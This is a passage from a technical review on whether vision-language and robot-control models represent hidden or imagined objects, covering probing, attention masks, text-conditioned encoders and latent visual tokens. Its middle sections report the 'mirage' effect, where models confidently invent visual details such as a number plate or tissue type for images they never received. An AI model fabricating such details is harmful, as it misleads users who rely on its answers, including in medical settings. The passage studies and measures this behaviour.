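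For task progress, a comparison with plain PaliGemma serves as a control for action training, and the probe on π0.5 did better than the one on PaliGemma. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the progress probe to raise an alarm when a robot fell behind schedule. They measured the probability that a failed run receives a higher alarm score than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. In simulation the result was 0.909, and 0.900 on tasks not used to train the probe. On a physical arm, where they scored individual moments instead of whole runs, the average was 0.78.

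The exception was pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any, where the probe trained on all six tasks scored 0.26, well below chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that probes trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on this one, so the activations did contain a usable signal, and the six-task probe must have failed to use it correctly. They suspect that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations enough, but the 0.84 score casts doubt on this.

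These progress probes averaged the activations over all tokens, and averaging can remove information a robot needs. Grant and colleagues showed this with sparse autoencoders on the action expert of π0.5. When the autoencoder reconstructed the 50 action slots separately, the robot succeeded in 81.3% of attempts, compared with 89.9% without reconstruction. When it reconstructed their average and copied the result into every slot, success fell to 3.3%, although the reconstruction kept more than 95% of the variance by the usual measure.

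Replacing every slot's activation with its recording's average can preserve 99% of the variance while removing all differences between slots. Suppose an activation averages 10 in half of all recordings and −10 in the other half, and that within each recording half the slots are 1 above the average and half are 1 below. The total variance is 10² + 1² = 101, and the replacement keeps 100 of it. In π0.5, the differences it removes separate approaching an object from gripping it and from finishing the task.

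The damage depends on the model and on how the reconstruction goes back into the network. SmolVLA performed equally well with averaged and separate slots, and X-VLA did better with averaged ones. In single tests on OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.5 and X-VLA, adding only the autoencoder's edit to the original activations, instead of replacing them, restored success to 73–100%. Nobody has reported that test for π0.5.

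The same arithmetic applies to image tokens. The colour of the table, the lighting and the position of the arm probably account for most of the variance in a robot's visual states, while the tilt of one small block probably accounts for very little. A reconstruction, or a similarity score between seen and hidden trials, could therefore exceed 95% even if the tilt were missing.

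## Whether language or memory can change the early visual layers

In the common design, the visual encoder takes only the current image's pixels as input, so neither the instruction nor anything the robot saw earlier can change its output. If a cup completely covers a block, a researcher can therefore rule out the encoder as a place to look for a representation of the hidden block without running an experiment. Some other designs feed words into the encoder or keep earlier images. Even in the common design, words can affect the image tokens later, in the backbone, if the attention mask allows it.

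### The fixed-image argument

The encoder is a function,

z = E(image),

where z stands for all the patch features. The weights inside E stay the same while the robot works. Suppose a researcher shows the robot the same picture of an upturned cup twice, first with the instruction "imagine a red block" and then with "imagine a blue block". E receives the same input both times and returns the same z, so any probe on z gives the same answer both times. If it is right in the first trial, it is wrong in the second. With n equally likely colours, the probe is right in 1/n of trials on average, however powerful it is.

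The same holds for every layer inside the encoder, because the first layer takes only pixels and each later layer takes only the output of the layer before it. It also holds for the image tokens as they enter the backbone, because the projector takes only patch features.

In a real experiment the pictures would vary a little from trial to trial. The argument then becomes

information(c; z) ≤ information(c; image),

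where c is the hidden or imagined content and information(c; z) is the amount by which z reduces uncertainty about c. If the researcher chooses c at random and it leaves no trace in the picture, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is too. A probe that still decodes the hidden block's colour from the encoder has found a clue in the picture, such as a red reflection under the rim of the cup, or a mistake in the experiment. Probing the encoder is therefore a useful check even though imagined content cannot appear there.

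Language can influence E during training. *OpenVLA* trained the encoder together with the rest of the model on robot demonstrations, so the instructions in those demonstrations helped set the encoder's weights. After training, though, E is the same function in every trial.

Whether the encoder runs when a robot is asked to imagine something depends on whether the researcher supplies an image. Without one, the encoder has no activations to probe, and the backbone receives only text. Given a blank image, the encoder divides it into identical squares, adds a different position embedding to each, and computes a full grid of vectors, which are generally not zero. These vectors encode the blank image, and the instruction "imagine a red block" does not change them. Some software may fill an empty camera slot with a black image, so a researcher testing the no-image case should check what the encoder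 receives.

The early visual layers encode the scene in view even when it is irrelevant to the task. If the robot is looking at a kitchen shelf with a red mug on it, a colour probe may output "red" whatever the robot is imagining. The researcher should therefore compare different instructions using the same picture. In the common design, changing the instruction does not change the visual code z at all, whereas in a person, feedback could change activity in early visual cortex.

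### Which tokens can attend to which

Inside the backbone, image tokens and words share one sequence, so their order and the attention mask determine whether words can change the image tokens. In Prismatic, the model behind OpenVLA, the image comes first, because *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) places the projected patch features to the left of the prompt. OpenVLA then uses a causal attention mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions:

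h_i(next) = F(h_1, …, h_i),

where h_i is the state at position i. The instruction comes after the image, so it cannot affect the image tokens in the first backbone layer, or in any later layer, since each layer uses the same mask. The fixed-image argument therefore extends to the image positions of the whole backbone.

OpenVLA also receives no earlier images, so what the robot saw before cannot affect its image tokens. The word "red" in an instruction can affect only the text positions and the action tokens that follow them.

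In π0, as in π0.5, image and prompt tokens can attend to each other. Black and colleagues put them in one block, followed by separate blocks for the joint positions and the actions, and no token can attend to a later block. The word "red" in the prompt can therefore change the image tokens even if the picture shows only a cup.

This mask also lets the cameras' image tokens influence one another. If a wrist camera can see under the rim of the cup, information about the block can reach the forward camera's image tokens, and a probe on those tokens would succeed even though the block isn't visible in the forward camera's picture. A researcher should therefore hide the block from every camera.

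Fine-tuning can change a model's attention rule. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* produced OpenVLA-OFT by replacing OpenVLA's causal mask with bidirectional attention, which lets every position draw on every other. The purpose was to compute all the actions in one pass instead of one number at a time, but the change also lets information from the instruction reach the image tokens.

| Model | Can the instruction change the encoder's output? | Can it change image tokens in the backbone? |
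|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | no | no |
| OpenVLA-OFT | no | yes |
| π0 | no | yes |

A mask limits which influences are possible, but a trained model may make little use of those it allows. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested robot models with instructions that conflicted with other cues. One family of models completed the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified it, but in none when the layout of the scene pointed to another task. In the same episodes, π0.5 followed the swapped instruction 28% of the time and completed neither task 42% of the time. These figures measure only behaviour, so the instruction may have changed the image tokens without changing the movement.

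### How a prompt changes image tokens

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, measured changes in image tokens directly. They studied Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, which answer questions but do not control robots. They put the prompt before the image so that the prompt could affect the image tokens. Most of their pictures showed three shapes in different colours, such as a red heart, a green triangle and a blue cross. Each shape covered a square of 4 by 4 image tokens.

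They first tested whether image tokens indicate which shape a question is about. For a prompt such as "What shapes are above the green square?", they trained a probe on the tokens of each shape to predict whether the question was about that shape. Accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers of the backbone and peaked in the middle to late layers. It stayed at chance in every layer when there was no prompt, and when the prompt described shapes without asking about them.

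To test whether the model uses this mark, Song and colleagues calculated the average difference between a shape's states when the question was about it and when it was not. They added this difference, or direction, to the states of other shapes. For example, when a picture contained one green shape and the model had to count the green shapes, adding the direction to the blue cross could make the model answer "2". Adding the direction changed the answer in about 60% of counting trials and in nearly all trials of the other two tasks. Random directions of the same size were less effective. Directions taken from the simple shapes also worked on photographs of everyday scenes, so the mark does not depend on a particular colour or shape.

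A second set of experiments examined the colours and shapes themselves. From pictures processed without any text, the researchers computed a direction for each property, for example

v(red) = [mean state of red shapes − mean state of all shapes], scaled to length 1.

The product h · v(red) measures how strongly an image token h represents red. Compared with a prompt that described the objects, the prompt "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" increased the corresponding measure for each object's shape and had little effect on the measure for colour. A prompt about colour increased the measure for colour and had little effect on the measure for shape. When two shapes overlapped, asking about either the front or the back one increased the measure for that one's colour and shape. The measure changed little for colours and shapes that were not in the picture.

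For questions about which shape was to the left or right of another, this strengthening appeared in late layers, several layers after the probe could identify the shape the question was about. Song and colleagues suggest that the model first identifies the relevant object and then strengthens its representation of that object's properties.

They also froze the relevant shape's image tokens from a given layer onwards, which made the model less confident in the right answer. But freezing stops all further processing at those positions, including changes unrelated to colour or shape, so a more specific test supports their interpretation better. In that test, adding a colour or shape direction at the relevant object changed the model's confidence much more than adding it at the other object.

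These effects all modulate the representation of an image that is present. The red heart was in the picture throughout, the encoder produced the same patch features for every prompt, and the prompt strengthened properties already in those features. When a cup covers a red block, the picture contains no red region for a prompt to strengthen.

The results for absent colours and shapes are the closest to the case of the covered block, but those prompts did not ask the model to imagine anything absent. A further test could apply the same measure to a blank picture after a prompt to imagine a red heart. But even an increase for "red" and "heart" could reflect labels copied from the prompt, because the researchers built the directions from categories.

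### Encoders that take words as input

Google's RT-1, a robot model from 2022, let the instruction adjust its image network by a method called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* uses the same method in OpenVLA-OFT+, a version for a two-armed robot. The model averages the vectors of the words in the instruction and computes two vectors from the average, γ and β. In every block of the encoder, it then changes the visual features F to

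F′ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β,

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The encoder's output now depends on two inputs, z = E(image, instruction), so the fixed-image argument no longer applies.

The words had a large effect on behaviour. Without FiLM, the two-armed robot went for the object named in the instruction only 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three objects. The experiments all used pictures of real scenes, but the formula also applies to a blank picture. Suppose each blank patch has the feature (0.2, 0.1) before position information is added. If "red" gives γ = (0.5, 0) and β = (0.3, 0), the patch becomes (0.6, 0.1). If "blue" gives γ = (0, 0.5) and β = (0, 0.3), it becomes (0.2, 0.45). A probe could easily tell the two instructions apart from the encoder's activations, even though the picture is blank in both cases.

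This would be poor evidence of an imagined block, because γ and β are the same for every patch. FiLM therefore initially changes the whole picture by the same rule, as a coloured filter does. Later layers can combine this change with the position embeddings, so a layout could emerge in principle, but the formula does not specify where a block would be. Averaging the word vectors may also discard word order. If the vectors do not depend on context, "the red block left of the blue cup" and "the blue block left of the red cup" produce the same γ and β.

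Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, let each patch draw on the words separately. Their model, SteerViT, takes an existing encoder such as DINOv2, keeps its weights fixed and adds a cross-attention layer to every second block. In these layers the queries come from the patches, and the keys and values come from the text. The result passes through a gate:

z(next) = z + tanh(α) × attention(z, words).

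Training starts with α = 0, and since tanh(0) = 0, the model is at first identical to the original encoder. It then learns to mark the patches that show what a phrase describes. Ruthardt and colleagues tested it by adding objects to pictures of kitchens, streets and other scenes, then checking whether each picture's closest match contained the same object. It did in 43.7% of cases with the original DINOv2, and in 96.0% with SteerViT when the text named the object.

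When the text named a wrong object, SteerViT's accuracy fell by 48.3 points to 47.7%, close to that of the original encoder. This shows that SteerViT depends on the text. The test measured only whether it could still find the object in the picture, not whether its features came to resemble those of the object named in the text.

The words mostly affect later layers. Ruthardt and colleagues compared SteerViT's whole-image summary with the original encoder's after every block. With DINOv2, the two summaries stayed similar until the final blocks. With SigLIP, they diverged in the middle blocks and partly converged again at the end. Patch features might behave differently, but these results suggest that giving an encoder access to words does not necessarily change its earliest layers much.

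With a blank image, SteerViT would still add something from the text, because the attention weights over the words sum to 1. If the text were a single token, its weight would be 1 at every patch, and the layer would add the same vector to each patch. With longer texts, the word weights could differ between patches, because the patches' position embeddings produce different queries. A word such as "left" could then affect one side of the grid more than the other.

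SteerViT's map of the described object would be misleading here. Its scores sum to 1 over all patches, so some patches must score above zero even if the picture is blank. A bright region would therefore not show that the encoder had produced a red block's features there. The researcher would do better to compare the patch features directly, and could set the gate to zero to check that any effect came from the words.

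*Query-Adaptive Recurrent Tokenization* (Balaji, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, QART, that uses text repeatedly but leaves the encoder unchanged. QART condenses 729 patch features from a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder into at most 32 vectors, called slots. It first selects the patches that seem relevant to a question, then refines the slots over several rounds, adding more if they do not reconstruct the selected features well enough. These rounds update only the slots, so the fixed-image argument still holds for the original patch features.

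The slots need more care because QART computes their starting values from the question alone. A probe that found "red" in them could be reading the question before any visual information had arrived. With a blank picture, QART might select no patches at all. Its measure of reconstruction quality would then be undefined, because

coverage = well-reconstructed selected patches / selected patches

would be 0/0. What happens next would depend on how the software handles that case. If QART did select some patches, it would try to reconstruct the features of a blank picture, which gives it no reason to produce those of a red block.

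### Stored pictures and stored states

Even when words cannot reach the encoder, a robot may still have stored visual information about the covered block. π0 stores its results for the images and the instruction and reuses them while it computes a movement. All ten rounds of that computation took 27 milliseconds on the graphics card that Black and colleagues used, so this storage ends long before anyone could ask about the block.

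Other models, such as π0.7, store whole frames. Diffusion Policy, a robot-control method that *OpenVLA* uses for comparison, receives two successive observations. When such a model encodes a stored picture of the red block, its encoder produces red-block features while the cup is down, but the recorded pixels are still a matching input. If an encoder combines several frames,

z = E(current image, earlier images),

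and the fixed-image argument requires the researcher to hold all of them fixed.

A researcher can test whether the decoded colour comes from stored frames by replacing them. After the cup covers the red block, the researcher swaps the stored frames of that block for frames of a blue one and leaves the current image unchanged. If the decoded colour changes from red to blue, it came from the stored frames. Removing the frames is also informative if the researcher clears any cached states at the same time.

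Reactivation also needs stored information, since a robot that retains nothing about the block's tilt cannot recover it. The robot would store this information as something like a compact code for the block, rather than as a picture or visual state, and a later process would turn it back into a sensory-level state. π0's attention mask lets words influence the image tokens, but the words would have to describe the tilt, and "red block" does not.

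A robot that acts as if an object were present may have neither kind of visual information. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a robot controlled by the model RDT-1B that failed to put a bowl in place and then poured ingredients where the bowl should have been. The paper attributes this to the model relying too much on the robot's joint positions and too little on the camera. If so, the robot could pour without any internal picture of a bowl.

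### Moving the camera

Instructions and memories can also change the encoder's output by moving the robot. Many arms carry a camera on the wrist, so an action a at one step affects the image at the next:

z(next) = E(image after a).

For example, a robot told to look for the red block may move its wrist over the place where the block disappeared. The camera still shows only the cup, but from a new angle, and a probe on the encoder may decode the hidden block's position from that angle. This doesn't contradict the fixed-image argument, because the image has changed. If the robot lifts the cup, the encoder receives the block's pixels again, which is ordinary perception.

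Eye movements cause a similar problem in studies of human memory, but researchers can avoid it more easily in a robot. They can record one sequence of images and feed the same pixels to the network under every instruction while the arm stays still.

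## What models represent when they are asked about images they were not given

A model asked what the block under a cup looks like, without being given a picture, may describe a scarlet block tilted to the left, in the same words it would use if the block were in view. Before treating such an answer as a sign of a sensory-level state, researchers need to know how much a network can do with text alone. The easiest way to find out is to test a model that has never processed an image.

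### Telling a text-only model to "see"

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3, a family of language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and no visual training. They gave the model a caption and asked it to imagine seeing the scene, imagine hearing it, or just imagine it. After the model wrote 128 tokens, they used mutual nearest neighbours to compare its averaged states with DINOv2's states for the matching pictures. The pictures came from two sets of 1,024, one from Wikipedia and one with unusually detailed captions.

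On the Wikipedia set, the word "see" increased the 32-billion-parameter model's match with DINOv2. On a set of captioned sound clips, it reduced the model's match with a network trained on sounds. The word "hear" did the reverse. The two prompts also moved the states in different directions, more clearly in larger models. On the Wikipedia set, a randomly chosen "see" state lies further towards the visual end than a randomly chosen "hear" state 92% of the time in the 4-billion-parameter model and 97% of the time in the largest.

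These results may mean that the prompt makes the model write a visual description, and that the states merely reflect the text. This explanation fits the evidence better than the alternative, that the prompt puts the model into a more visual state. When Wang and colleagues took the states from a single pass over the prompt and caption, before the model had written anything, adding "see" lowered the match with DINOv2. Removing the sensory words from the finished text by rewriting it also lowered the match. The match grew as the model wrote more, up to 256 tokens, and "describe" could produce a better match than "imagine". When the model rewrote its visual description as a description of sounds, its states moved away from DINOv2 and towards the audio network.

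Wang and colleagues checked whether the prompt only primes the last layer to produce visual words. They ruled this out because the effect appears throughout the network. But every layer processes the text written so far, so the effect would also appear throughout the network if it came entirely from that text. A better test would be to run a description written under the "see" prompt through the model again under a neutral prompt. If the match with DINOv2 stayed the same, the prompt would affect the match only through the words it elicited.

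The words have to be the right ones, since adding ten random visual attributes to each caption made the match worse. Given a caption about a beetle's smell, the model described a small, dark insect with a hard shell, although the caption mentioned neither the colour nor the shell. It had evidently learned from text what beetles tend to look like. It could use such knowledge to infer that a block has flat faces and straight edges, but not that a particular block was turned by 34 degrees.

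The "see" prompt also helped slightly with questions about pictures. A vision-language model captioned the pictures, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered yes-or-no questions from the captions alone. Its accuracy on 2,334 questions rose from 64.78% to 67.14%, or about 55 more correct answers. In one example, the caption described people skating on a frozen river, and the question asked whether the artwork was a painting. Under the neutral prompt, the model answered no because the caption didn't mention a painting. Under the "see" prompt, it recalled the winter scenes of the Dutch painter Hendrick Avercamp and answered yes. That answer required knowledge of art history and didn't depend on picturing the river.

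### An imagery task solved in words

Some tasks seem harder to solve this way. In one, introduced by psychologists in 1989, people imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom centre. Most people need a moment before they recognise an umbrella. Supporters of the depictive view of imagery took the task as strong evidence, since the answer seems to require inspecting a mental picture.

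In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave language models 60 such puzzles as text. They had invented 48 of the puzzles so that these could not have been in the models' training data. They also tested 100 people. Other participants and the researchers rated how well each answer fitted the intended shape. People earned 54.7% of the possible points on average, and the best models scored 9.4% to 12.2% above that. OpenAI's reasoning models did best when they could write more reasoning before answering.

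McCarty and Morales consider several explanations. On the propositional account, which Pylyshyn would have favoured, the model works through descriptions such as "the curve is now on top and the hook hangs below its centre". On the pictorial account, it would need something like an internal image. They doubt this because no known feature of these models provides one, and because making models draw each step did not help. GPT-4.1 averaged 2.12 out of 5 without drawings and 1.93 with them, and Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 1.91 to 2.04. The drawing results are weak evidence against internal images, though, because a bad drawing can mislead a model whatever its internal states are like.

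The models may instead represent where the parts are but not how they look. Researchers on human imagery draw a similar distinction between spatial and object imagery, partly because some patients with brain damage lose conscious images but can still reason about space. Such a representation would be more than a label because it would contain a layout, but it would lack shade and texture.

The paper's emphasis changed between versions. The first version had "propositional reasoning-based mental imagery" in its title, while the revised version uses the phrase "emergent mental imagery" and discusses the spatial explanation at some length. Its conclusion still uses the older phrase, so McCarty and Morales have not switched to the pictorial account. We cannot tell which explanation is right from scores alone. The one participant with the lowest possible score on the imagery questionnaire came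 fifth out of 100, so even in people, success on this task is poor evidence of a mental picture.

### Confident answers about missing images

Vision-language models have visual layers, and they often answer questions about images they were not given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) called this the mirage effect in *Mirage*. They wrote 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?", covering 20 subjects from X-rays to floor plans, and sent them without images to models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Every model answered confidently more than 60% of the time on average. With an added standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

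GPT-5 judged the answers only on whether they expressed doubt or mentioned that the image was missing. A confident answer from general knowledge would therefore count as a mirage even if it described nothing visual. Still, many answers contained invented visual detail. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate reading BYR 3342 and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described the filtering units of a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the branching fibres of heart muscle.

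For the covered block, a precise angle would be good evidence of reactivation if it matched the angle the model had seen before. The number plate can't be checked this way because the model was never given an image. A language model can make up a specific number plate without an image, just as it can make up an address for a character in a novel.

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six benchmarks, three medical and three general, and tested four models on them. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and the result averaged 70% to 80%. This ratio makes the models look more independent of images than they are, because guessing also earns points. On MMMU-Pro, for example, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of the questions correctly without images and 76.0% with them, which gives 63%. If guessing among four options would earn 25%, the part above chance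 is

(47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 45%.

That is still a lot for questions that are supposed to require a picture.

Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in the models' written reasoning with and without images, though they support this with examples rather than a blind comparison. Stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with every image removed. On unseen questions, it beat all the large vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model has no visual encoder, so its descriptions of X-rays must come from regularities in the questions and answers.

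When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. This might suggest that the model does more than guess when it proceeds as though an image were there. They infer that it works differently in that case, though they describe their account of the mechanism as inferential. The model may instead answer more cautiously after being told that something is missing, or reason worse when the prompt departs from the usual benchmark format.

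### Probing for mirage answers

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) examines activations to find out whether a model given an image sometimes answers as it would have without it, and whether a probe can detect this.

They ran each question with and without its image, then labelled the answer given with the image, calling it "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and used largely the same words, and "non-mirage-like" if the response without the image was that the model could not answer. They discarded ambiguous cases. The label is rough, because an answer based on careful analysis of an X-ray is still labelled "mirage-like" if it matches what the model would have guessed without the image.

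To stop the probes from exploiting differences in subject matter, the researchers had another model rephrase each question four times. When one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another did not, they paired the two answers, which share an image and almost the same question. They trained four kinds of probe on two open vision-language models, Ovis2.5 2B and Qwen3-VL 32B. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs, where chance is 50%. VQA-RAD is a set of questions about radiology images, and "all" combines it with two other benchmarks.

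| Probe | Ovis, VQA-RAD | Ovis, all | Qwen, VQA-RAD | Qwen, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer | 75.0% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| Small network, one layer | 72.2% | 72.8% | 72.4% | 60.4% |
| Linear, all layers joined | 67.0% | 64.0% | 67.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear, with-image minus without-image state | 97.4% | 91.8% | 96.0% | 77.4% |
| Words of the answer only | 61.9% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 52.2% |

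The difference probe's high scores may be misleading. The label depends on whether the model's answer mentioned that the image was missing, and this probe also receives activations from the run without the image. If those activations include those from the answer tokens, the probe may be detecting that mention.

The ordinary linear probes avoid this problem, and they mostly beat the classifier that used only words. An exception is one set of Ovis probes for a medical benchmark, which had only 18 training examples and scored 63.3% against the classifier's 66.7%. The classifier checks only which words and word pairs occur, so a better text classifier might narrow the gap. The probes' advantage therefore does not establish that they detect visual information.

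Ben-Levi and colleagues found no mirage signal in the visual encoder or the projector. Each pair of questions comes with the same image, so the encoder's output is identical for both. The null result would have been the same whether or not the model formed an internal picture later on.

These models put the image before the question and use causal attention, so the image tokens are also identical within each pair in every layer of the backbone. Anything the probes learned from the pairs must therefore come from the question and answer tokens.

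Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage answers. In the "textual bias" kind, the model answers from patterns in the wording. In the "spurious image" kind, it constructs false visual content internally and answers from that. In their abstract, they locate spurious images in the model's visual representations, but in their conclusion they call the distinction a hypothesis. They ran no causal test of it, such as patching or removing the supposed image.

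The evidence for spurious images comes mainly from VQA-RAD, where the probes worked best. A language model judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers required the image, compared with 58% and 50% on the other benchmarks. However, it judged the same of 99% of the VQA-RAD questions with non-mirage-like answers. The 98% figure therefore reflects the kind of questions VQA-RAD contains, and is little evidence of how mirages arise.

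They also measured how much the question's wording helps a model find the right answer:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so on VQA-RAD the wording made the right answer less likely. This is evidence against one simple form of textual bias, but it doesn't show that the model used an imagined X-ray. The model might just be more likely to answer "no" whenever a question mentions a rare disease.

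### Training models to decline

If mirage answers came from a faulty visual encoder, repairing them would presumably require changing the encoder. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, left it frozen. They argue that the cause lies in ordinary training, which barely punishes a model for ignoring images and never rewards it for declining to answer. The extra loss from ignoring the image is

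H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

where H measures uncertainty about the answer A, Q is the question and V the image. Suppose every question asks for a block's colour and 90% of the blocks are red. Always relying on the question leaves an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, which the image would remove. With equal numbers of red and blue blocks, the image is worth a full bit. If every block is red, it is worth nothing, and a model that ignores it does just as well.

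Their method first trains the projector to match each question with its correct image. It then trains a small set of added weights in the language model, using every question four times: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain, and a wrong image from another domain. In the last three cases, the correct response is to decline to answer.

They applied the full method to ten vision-language models, some of them several times with different random seeds. Before training, the models gave mirage answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of the questions with an invalid image. After training, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%. These rates are probably too high, because only about 60% of the answers the automatic judge called mirages were mirages according to human labels, but the fall is much too large to be explained by this error.

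Tests on Qwen2.5-VL 7B show which training examples mattered. In these tests, only the added weights in the language model changed.

| Training examples | Mirages, black image | Mirages, wrong image, same domain | Mirages, wrong image, other domain | Declined with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right image only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
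| Right and black images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Right image, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

More training with correct images made the problem worse, as the argument about training predicts. Training with black images taught the model to decline when the image was black, but not to check whether an ordinary photograph showed what the question was about. Even after training on the full set, the problem remained in some cases where the wrong image resembled the right one, such as when both were chest X-rays. As a side effect, the model now declined 22% of the questions it should have answered.

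The encoder and projector were unchanged in these tests, so a black image gave the backbone exactly the same image tokens before and after training. The original model usually answered as if it could see something, while the trained model declined to answer. At least a large part of the mirage effect therefore comes from how the language model responds to its input. Ahmed and colleagues draw a similar conclusion but note that their evidence does not show which part of the model causes it to answer or decline.

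Whether the original model formed a spurious image is a separate matter. A network might construct something image-like and then learn not to report it, just as a person can imagine a block and still say that none is visible. Ahmed and colleagues themselves describe mirages as imputation, in which the model fills in a likely image:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p(v | q),

where the sum runs over possible images v. It is tempting to read this as a description of mental imagery. But if the probabilities match the training data, the right-hand side is just p(a | q), the probability of the answer given the question. Averaging over pictures of blocks, nine in ten of them red, gives "red" a probability of 0.9. A model that has only learned that the answer is usually "red" gives it the same probability, without representing any picture.

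### Labels, sensory states and robots

These five studies tested text-only language models, commercial chat models and open vision-language models, but no VLAs. A label-level state or a written description is enough to explain each result. The imagery puzzles come closest to requiring a spatial explanation. To support that explanation, a researcher would have to find the positions of the D and the J in a model's activations before the model had described them in words.

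A robot could well show mirage behaviour. If its training recordings all come from working cameras, it has not been trained to stop when the picture is black, and it might reach confidently for a block just as a model confidently describes an image it was not given. The reach would be even harder to interpret than a description, because the robot may have learned where blocks usually stand.

In one respect, though, some VLAs are better subjects than the models in the mirage studies, because the instruction can affect their image tokens. In Ovis and Qwen3-VL, asking about a missing block cannot change the image tokens of a black picture, so the request could not bring back a sensory-level state there. The attention mask of π0.5 lets the instruction reach the image tokens, so with black frames from every camera, "pick up the red block" and "pick up the blue block" could produce different image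 tokens. A researcher could then examine whether the difference contains anything beyond the two colour words.

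## Visual content that models generate for themselves

Some models produce visual content before they answer or move. The design of the models in the mirage studies did not require this step. If a model draws the block under the cup, or computes features for it, researchers can examine that specific state.

Visual content that a model generates for itself takes three forms. The backbone's hidden states (its activations while it runs) may encode a scene that no camera recorded. The model may produce latent visual tokens, continuous vectors trained to represent visual content, between the words of its reasoning. Or it may generate a whole picture and then take that picture as input.

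| Visual content | Where it arises | Do the encoder's layers run again? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | backbone, while the model writes words or actions | no |
| Latent visual tokens | last backbone layer, then back into the first | no |
| Generated pictures | an image generator inside or outside the model | yes, if the picture goes through the encoder |

### Hidden states that follow a puzzle

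*Do Multimodal Models Imagine Electric Sheep?* (2026) concerns the first form. A Qwen3.5 model was trained only to write out the sequence of actions that solves a puzzle. Its hidden states came to encode the puzzle's intermediate states, even though the model never saw them.

It is easy to see why training would favour this. The state of a puzzle after n actions is

s(n) = T(s(n−1), a(n)),

where a(n) is the latest action and T stands for the rules. A model that keeps track of s(n) can choose the next action better than one that doesn't.

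The same formula makes the decoding hard to interpret, because the starting state and the actions together determine every later state, and the model has both in its input. A flexible decoder could therefore apply the rules itself and output a state that the network never computed. The result is convincing only to the extent that a simple decoder works, and works better on the trained model than on the same model before puzzle training.

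A hidden state that represents a puzzle can also be close to a verbal description. In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) excluded grid puzzles from their test of machine imagery because a short text such as "Piece A is at (0, 1)" captures everything that matters. A hidden state with only that content would record the layout of the pieces but not their appearance.

Adding sixteen visual tokens to each step raised the share of puzzles the Qwen3.5 model solved from 83% to 89%. To attribute this gain to the tokens' content, researchers have to replace the tokens with uninformative ones and check whether the gain disappears. Several similar models have done badly on this test.

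### How a model learns to produce latent visual tokens

*Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called Mirage, which is unrelated to the mirage effect. Each training example included a helper image showing a useful intermediate step, such as the map of a maze with the correct path drawn in red arrows. The researchers ran the helper image through the vision-language model to get the image's patch features, then averaged these into a few vectors. The model learned to write the first part of its reasoning, output vectors close to the averaged ones, and then continue in words.

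The loss in this first stage is

L = L(visual) + γ L(text),

where L(visual) depends on the angle between the model's vectors and the correct ones, L(text) is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words, and γ sets the balance. In the second stage, Yang and colleagues dropped L(visual) and let the model continue from its own vectors. They reasoned that forcing the model to reproduce image features would distract it from answering correctly.

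After training, the model gets no helper image. When it switches to visual mode, it feeds the vector from its last backbone layer back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. A latent visual token therefore passes through the whole backbone but never through the encoder, which only helped supply the training targets.

*Learning Modal-mixed Chain-of-thought Reasoning with Latent Embeddings* (2026) connects the generated vectors to the visual encoder more explicitly. A separate decoder produces these vectors from the backbone's states. Their training targets come from the model's own visual encoder and the layer that connects it to the backbone, so the vectors should have the same format as features of real images.

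Averaging removes detail even when the format is right. If a model averages 256 patch features into eight vectors, each vector covers 32 patches. In the earlier example of a table 80 centimetres wide, a small block fills one or two patches. Averaging these with about thirty patches of bare table could remove the information about the block's tilt.

Mirage's latent tokens raised the share of mazes solved from 72% to 76% for a model trained only on answers, and from 47% to 58% for a model trained to reason in words before answering. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tokens contain meaningful visual cues, but training on helper images could also have raised the scores by improving the rest of the network.

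### Replacing the tokens

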